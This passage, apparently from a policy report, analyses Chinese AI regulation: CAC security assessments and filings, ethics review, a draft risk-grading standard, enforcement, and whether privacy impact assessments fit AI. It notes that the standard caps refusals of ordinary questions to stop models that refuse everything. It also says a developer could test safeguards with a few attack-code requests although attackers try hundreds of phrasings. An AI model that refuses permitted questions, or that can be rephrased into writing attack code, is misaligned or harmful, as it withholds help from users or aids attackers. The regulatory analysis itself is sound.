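| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

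The requirement in the last row stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. A chatbot that declined every question about Chinese history would do well on forbidden topics but fail on ordinary ones. The standard also rules out collecting data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

These thresholds are much easier to check than the PIPL's "major influence" or "suited to the degree of risk", but they are crude. A model can fail 100 of 1,000 main questions and still pass, and an insulting joke counts as much as advice that could kill someone. The discrimination questions test what the model writes about groups of people, so they wouldn't reveal whether a lender's software refuses more loans to one group than to another.

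The provider then submits its results to the provincial CAC office, along with its security self-assessment, test questions, keyword lists and data-labelling rules. Officials test the model with their own questions before the file goes to the central CAC, which issues a filing number. A firm that builds a product on someone else's filed model can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office instead.

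In practice, the CAC expects a generative AI service to have a filing number before it opens to the public and to display that number to users. The filing therefore works much like a permit, although Chinese law classes it as a lighter requirement. The 2023 measures don't explicitly require filing before launch, and the algorithm rules they refer to allow ten working days after a service begins. Separate rules from 2018 do require a security assessment before a new service with opinion or mobilisation capacity goes online.

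Many companies have been through this process. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) counts more than 700 generative AI models registered with the CAC by the end of 2025 and another 48 services in March 2026. Filings under all the algorithm rules total more than 6,000.

The CAC has also proposed extending security assessments to chatbots that act as friends or partners. Its December 2025 draft, reproduced in Huanqiu's notice of the consultation (2025), covers services that simulate a human personality and engage the public emotionally. Its legal bases include the PIPL and the regulations on minors. A provider would assess the service at launch and again when it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment would cover effects on people as well as security, including how long people use the service and how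 it responds to a user in crisis.

### Ethics: review at the research stage

Ethics review can begin earliest of these assessments, while a project is still being planned. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review on 3 April 2026, effective the same day. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives an unofficial translation of the final text. The measures apply to AI research, development and other activities that may raise ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

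In most cases the reviewers work for the same organisation as the researchers. The project leader applies to an in-house ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. The application must describe the algorithms, the sources of data, the testing methods, the expected uses and the groups of people they concern. It must also contain an assessment of the ethical risks and a plan for controlling them. At least five committee members meet to decide, and the committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

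The committee considers six matters:

- whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks
- whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are fair
- whether the system is robust and people can intervene in it
- whether the developer discloses its purpose, logic and risks
- whether logs make it possible to trace what happened
- whether the project protects privacy

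Several of these fill gaps in Article 56 of the PIPL. The committee has to look for bias and test robustness, and the question about social value comes closer to the PIPL's necessity test than anything in the generative AI standard does. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it, and can take longer over complex cases. Two members can carry out a simplified review of a low-risk project. After approval, the committee normally checks the project at least once every 12 months and can suspend it.

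Certain projects also need outside experts. After the first review, an expert group organised by the government has 30 days to examine the committee's opinion. The list currently covers three kinds of development:

- human–machine integration systems with a significant effect on behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or personal health is at risk

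Software that chooses a patient's treatment without a doctor would need review by the experts. Our credit model wouldn't, because refusing a loan isn't a safety or health risk as the list uses those terms. The model might not need an ethics review at all, unless unfair refusals count as a risk to dignity or public order.

Under Article 26, an activity may no longer need re-examination by outside experts if it already goes through registration, filing or approval and that procedure includes ethical compliance. The in-house committee must still review it. This exception could apply to most public chatbots, which can influence opinion and so would otherwise seem to need expert re-examination followed by CAC filing.

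The translated articles don't require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs' commentary says companies must. The articles permit a link between the two procedures but don't create one. How much Article 26 matters will depend on what the CAC asks for in its filing forms.

### A draft scale for AI risk

None of these procedures sorts all AI applications by risk, but a draft national standard could supply a common scale. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would first classify an application by its setting, its task, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then grade it by the likelihood and severity of harm, on five levels from low to "extraordinarily major". If more than one level applied, the application would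 receive the highest.

The draft's risk list covers computer systems, information, the physical world, human cognition and ethics. This is much broader than the security incidents in the PIPIA standard, so a wrongful loan refusal might now count as a separate risk. The lender's model would be classed as decision support in finance if an employee made the final choice, and perhaps as something riskier if it decided alone.

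For now the grade would carry no consequences. Regulators could later require outside testing or government review for AI in the top two levels, much as the scholars' drafts reserve heavier duties for listed or critical AI. It's unclear when the standard will be final. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give 13 September 2027 as the end of the consultation, but this may be a mistake for 2026, which would make the consultation the usual 60 days. Meanwhile, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a non-binding document from September, has an appendix on how to grade AI safety risks.

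### Which assessment controls entry to the market

The facial recognition assessment is the closest to Articles 55 and 56 because it is a PIPIA with more detailed questions. Neither it nor the assessment for minors lets the CAC approve or reject a system before launch. An ethics committee can stop a project, but it usually belongs to the organisation proposing the project.

The security assessment and filing for generative AI has the most influence over what reaches the public, because the provider has to satisfy a regulator first. Its requirements are also the furthest from the PIPL's. The CAC examines what the model will generate, but the provider never has to show that the service is necessary or work out who would be worse off because of it. A lender can therefore start refusing loans with its credit model while keeping the impact assessment in its own files, but a chatbot that explains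 those refusals to applicants will probably have to go through the CAC before launch.

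## Does the privacy model suit AI?

The case for extending the PIPIA to AI in general depends on four claims:

- a duty to assess changes what organisations do
- the harms of AI resemble those of misused personal data
- firms can assess themselves honestly
- a new duty would add more than paperwork

In *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* (2024), Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi, who work at a state research institute and a ministry laboratory, call algorithmic impact assessment the main current approach to governing algorithms. But they complain that the assessments cover too wide a range of systems and use opaque methods. One can therefore favour assessing AI and still doubt that the PIPIA is the right model for it.

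### What regulators have punished

Chinese regulators do enforce the PIPL. In 2024 the CAC warned or fined 4,046 website platforms and took down 200 apps for data protection and cybersecurity violations, according to DLA Piper's *China recent enforcement trends* (2025). CCTV News' *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) reported in September that police had handled 38,000 administrative cases in their 2026 campaign over failures to protect networks, data or personal information, and had publicly named 652 apps that collected personal information illegally.

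The published cases rarely mention impact assessments. The CAC described ten of its own cases in September 2026, reproduced in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), and did not cite a missing PIPIA in any of them. In the most telling case, a property company in Chongqing installed more than ten cameras on its premises and stored over 5,000 customers' faces, partly to match customers with agents for marketing. Facial data is sensitive, so the company needed a PIPIA, but the regulator warned and fined it for not informing customers properly and not getting their separate consent. The 38,000 police cases may well include a penalty for a missing PIPIA, since the ministry described only ten of them, but no prominent example has emerged.

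Shanghai's CAC office imposed the largest recent fine for a missing assessment, 10 million yuan, on the travel company Ctrip for failing to meet the security assessment requirements for data exports. The fine was a record for breaches of the export rules, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). The security assessment differs from a PIPIA in that the CAC carries it out, whereas a firm writes its own PIPIA.

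Two of the CAC's ten cases also involved AI services that skipped their security assessment. A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini-program for AI chat and image generation without the assessment or the required labels on AI content, and the regulator ordered it offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to several firms' large models, also without the assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem, a much weaker deterrent than losing the product.

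Regulators probably find a missing filing easier to spot than a missing PIPIA. Anyone can check whether a public chatbot displays a filing number, but an official has to ask for a PIPIA to learn that it doesn't exist.

Enforcement of the rules on automated decisions is also limited. Hunter Dorwart, the Bird & Bird lawyer, wrote in 2023 that, to his knowledge, nobody had enforced them (in the forum presented by Webster and Zhou). From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and other agencies ran a campaign against harmful platform algorithms, including those that charge some customers more for the same thing, but it relied heavily on platforms to inspect and correct themselves. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) identifies three priorities for 2026: transfers abroad, data collection by apps and the software components inside them, and security incidents. The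 credit model from the earlier sections could unfairly reject applicants without falling under any of these priorities.

In April 2026, three agencies announced another campaign, which does cover financial services. But the high-risk app practices listed in China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) are matters such as vague privacy policies and collecting data before the user consents.

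Compliance audits may eventually reveal missing assessments. Since 1 May 2025, handlers with data on more than 10 million people have had to audit themselves at least once every two years, so some have probably not finished their first audit. Firms don't have to publish the results, and outsiders can't tell how often auditors find an assessment missing or worthless.

The duty could still work without direct penalties, because regulators punish conduct that an honest assessment would catch. One of the CAC's ten cases concerns a running app in Zhejiang that demanded access to location, phone and storage all at once, supposedly to prevent cheating, and disabled its running features for anyone who refused. Assessing necessity, as Article 56 requires, should have exposed the problem before launch. A firm that fears such a case has a reason to do its PIPIA properly even if nobody asks to see it.

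It is plausible that impact assessments change what firms launch, but there is little evidence that they do. A convincing test would compare firms' plans before their assessments with what they launched afterwards, which outsiders can't easily do while the reports are private. European experience doesn't settle the question either. AWO (2023), a data rights agency, argued in a legal opinion that the GDPR's assessment left gaps in how firms consider fundamental rights in advance, but it analysed legal texts and didn't measure what firms did. For now, there is better evidence that regulators enforce the assessments they expect to receive than that they enforce those firms keep in their own files.

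### Harms that involve no personal data

The credit model makes AI harms look much like privacy harms because it uses people's data to make decisions about them. Mei Xiaying (2022), a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, argues in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* that the PIPL should control risks to society as well as protect individual rights, with measures that match the size of the risk. On this reading, a PIPIA is already a kind of general risk assessment, and extending it to AI would be a fairly small step.

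Even Article 55's catch-all applies only to "other personal information processing activities" (as translated in Prighter's *Obligations of Personal Information Processors*), and some of the most serious AI risks don't involve any personal information.

A general-purpose AI model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack without any information about the victims. In April 2026, police in Kunming traced an attack on a resident's home server to a man named Liu. He had learned of a serious flaw in that brand of server, collected server addresses in bulk and written a script to attack them automatically, according to CCTV News. The report doesn't mention AI, but if someone like Liu asked a model to write the script, the model would need only a description of the flaw and of the server's software.

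The model's developer may have had to do a PIPIA before training, since text from the web contains personal information, some of it sensitive. The assessment would consider the people whose details are in the training data. The server's owner might not be one of them, and the model's ability to write working attack code doesn't concern anyone's personal information.

Article 42 of the 2024 Scholars' Draft would close much of this gap on paper, because it covers security risks and the public interest whether or not a product uses personal data. An assessor could hardly ignore cyberattacks. But the article doesn't require tests of what the model can do, or set a level of danger at which the developer must withhold the model. A developer could ask the model for attack code a few times, record the refusals and call its safeguards effective, even though a determined attacker would try hundreds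 of phrasings.

The timing is a problem too. Article 42 requires the assessment before the firm provides the product, so a firm could use a dangerous model internally for months without assessing it. The draft also excludes free and open-source AI, so a developer that lets anyone download its model might not have to assess it at all. This exclusion looks like a mistake for highly capable models, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

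It is also hard for developers to assess a model whose later uses they can't foresee. Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model that reads and summarises documents, and a year later our lender uses it to read bank statements and recommend which applicants to refuse. The developer couldn't have compared refusal rates between groups of applicants before release, because nobody had designed the loan product yet.

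The PIPL works fairly well in this case. As the handler, the lender must do a PIPIA before it starts processing applicants' data, whoever built the model. The lender also knows its applicants and how a refusal would affect them. It may know little about the model's training data or weaknesses, but the CASS draft's duties on developers would narrow that gap.

Article 42 is weaker here because a customer can find a new use for a product that hasn't changed. The developer wouldn't have to repeat its assessment, and the lender might be a "user" with no duty under the article. An organisation that used the model in an unforeseen way, without personal data, might not be covered by either the draft or the PIPL.

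Wang Yuxiao and colleagues would focus assessment on the stage where organisations apply an algorithm. They want assessors to sort systems by an initial estimate of risk, then examine input data, outputs, arrangements for human intervention and responses to individuals' requests. This would suit the lender but do little about the attack script, because the danger there comes from what the model can do before anyone builds an application with it. *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (2024), an article on algorithmic fairness, likewise finds a gap in Chinese rules around general-purpose AI. It proposes an impact assessment that gives equal weight to legality and necessity, but Article 42 leaves necessity out.

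Protecting privacy can make an AI harm harder to find. To learn whether its model refuses disabled applicants more often than others with the same finances, a lender has to know who is disabled. That is health information, which the PIPL discourages it from collecting. The European Union addressed this conflict in a July 2026 amendment to its AI Act. Developers of high-risk systems may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, is not adequate. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The PIPL has no such exception, so a Chinese lender would have to justify the collection under the ordinary rules, and a cautious lender might choose not to test at all.

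### Firms as their own assessors

A lender that rates its own model as a severe risk has to delay the launch or pay for changes. If it rates the model as a medium risk, it can go ahead, and probably nobody outside the firm will read the report. This incentive can sway even an honest assessor, because terms like "necessary" and "effective" are vague enough to allow optimistic judgments.

One of the CAC's ten cases shows how much a physical check can add. A weak password at a hospital in Henan had exposed patients' records, and the local regulator ordered the hospital to fix its systems. When officials came back, they found 700 vulnerabilities, including 73 high-risk ones that attackers could exploit, and security equipment that no longer worked because its licences had expired. A written assessment could easily have listed that equipment as a protective measure. However, this was a security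 failure at one hospital, and the CAC presumably publicises bad cases.

Wang Zhaoyu (2023), of Tsinghua University's law school, argues in *生成式人工智能视阈下算法审计的制度构建与路径创新* that technical audits should accompany written compliance audits. For the credit model, a technical auditor could submit thousands of invented applications in pairs that differ in one detail, such as home district, and compare the decisions. This test would reveal a difference that a lawyer who read only the lender's policies would miss.

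Article 42 lets a firm hire a third party to do the assessment, which could bring in this kind of skill. However, the firm would choose and pay the assessor, and could hire a different one after a harsh report. Jia Kai (2024), a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that the effect of China's 2024 technical requirements for generative AI depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors understand and apply them. Jia still regards the requirements as an important starting point, because the authorities can learn from experience and revise them. That argument is fair, but regulators can learn this way only if they see enough assessments.

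The 2024 draft requires yearly reports to the regulator for critical AI. These would make it riskier to write a misleading assessment, since an official could compare the assessment with later complaints. But a developer may replace its model several times between reports, and a credit model might not count as critical.

The CAC's August 2026 proposal for very large handlers would involve outsiders in the assessment process through a supervisory committee. According to Caixin's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026), the proposal carries out the PIPL's "gatekeeper" provision for big platforms. Under the CAC's *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）* (2026), a senior manager would oversee impact assessments and audits and report regularly to the committee. If the firm ignored the manager's compliance advice without good reason, the manager could report directly to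 the provincial CAC office. Reed Smith adds that an outside member would chair the committee and that regulators could order a firm to dissolve a committee that didn't do its job.

Much would depend on whether the outsiders could challenge the firm without risking dismissal, because oversight isn't independent if a firm can remove its critics at will. The proposal's 2025 forerunner covered the outsiders' qualifications, terms of office and grounds for dismissal, according to MLex's *China drafts rules for personal-data oversight committees for large platforms* (2025).

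Even a strong committee would leave most of the problem unsolved. Our lender, with 400,000 applicants, is far below the threshold of 10 million people, so it would not need a committee. The committees would supervise the protection of personal information, so one at an AI company could examine how the company collected its training data without asking whether the model can write attack scripts.

The CASS Model Law has a provision that suits AI better. In the forum presented by Webster and Zhou, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI notes that version 1.0 would require an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to produce a yearly "social responsibility report" on foundation models. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, says the body would oversee the model's development, so its members could ask about dangerous capabilities before release. Neither mentions a power to stop a release.

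### Overlapping assessments

A lender that adds a face scan and a chatbot to its loan app may already need a PIPIA for the credit model, another for the face scan, a filing for the facial data and a security assessment for the chatbot. Regulators are still adding requirements. In September 2026 The Beijing News' *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) reported that the police ministry and other departments had issued new measures on risk assessment for network data. An AI law with its own assessment would add another requirement.

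Companies have complained about overlapping assessments for years. In December 2021 the US-China Business Council (2021), which represents more than 260 firms, objected in *关于《网络数据安全管理条例（征求意见稿）》的反馈意见* that a draft data regulation repeated the PIPL's security assessment for exports, extended it to all data, and used different definitions and review methods. The complaint was specific and reasonable, though business groups usually want fewer rules. The final regulation, in force since January 2025, calls for better coordination between compliance audits, risk assessments for important data and export assessments to avoid repetition, but it doesn't merge them.

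Dorwart's answer, that one assessment can serve several laws, works well for the factual groundwork. The lender can map its data and describe its human review of refusals once, then use both in every report. But it must still meet separate deadlines and report to different recipients, and a test of whether the chatbot produces forbidden content can't show whether the credit model is fair.

The EU has written this kind of reuse into law. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, before they first use certain high-risk systems. A European version of our lender would be covered. Under the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the lender must describe:

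- how the system fits into its lending process
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm they might suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the lender will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The lender must then notify the regulator of the results on a standard form, and update the assessment if the facts change.

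Before the July 2026 amendment, the text, which the European Commission's *Article 27* reproduces, said only that the new assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment where their contents overlapped. The lender may now refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in. It could probably reuse its description of the lending process and some of its risk analysis, but its plan for handling harm and complaints would be more likely to need new work.

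Nobody yet knows whether this saves effort or just encourages copying. The European Union postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

If China allowed the same reuse under something like Article 42, the lender would mainly have to add an analysis of bias and of effects on the public interest. That analysis would add little unless the law required real tests rather than written assurances. The gain would be larger for the software that balances a power grid, which needs no PIPIA. A general duty might be the first to require its developer to document what happens if the software fails.
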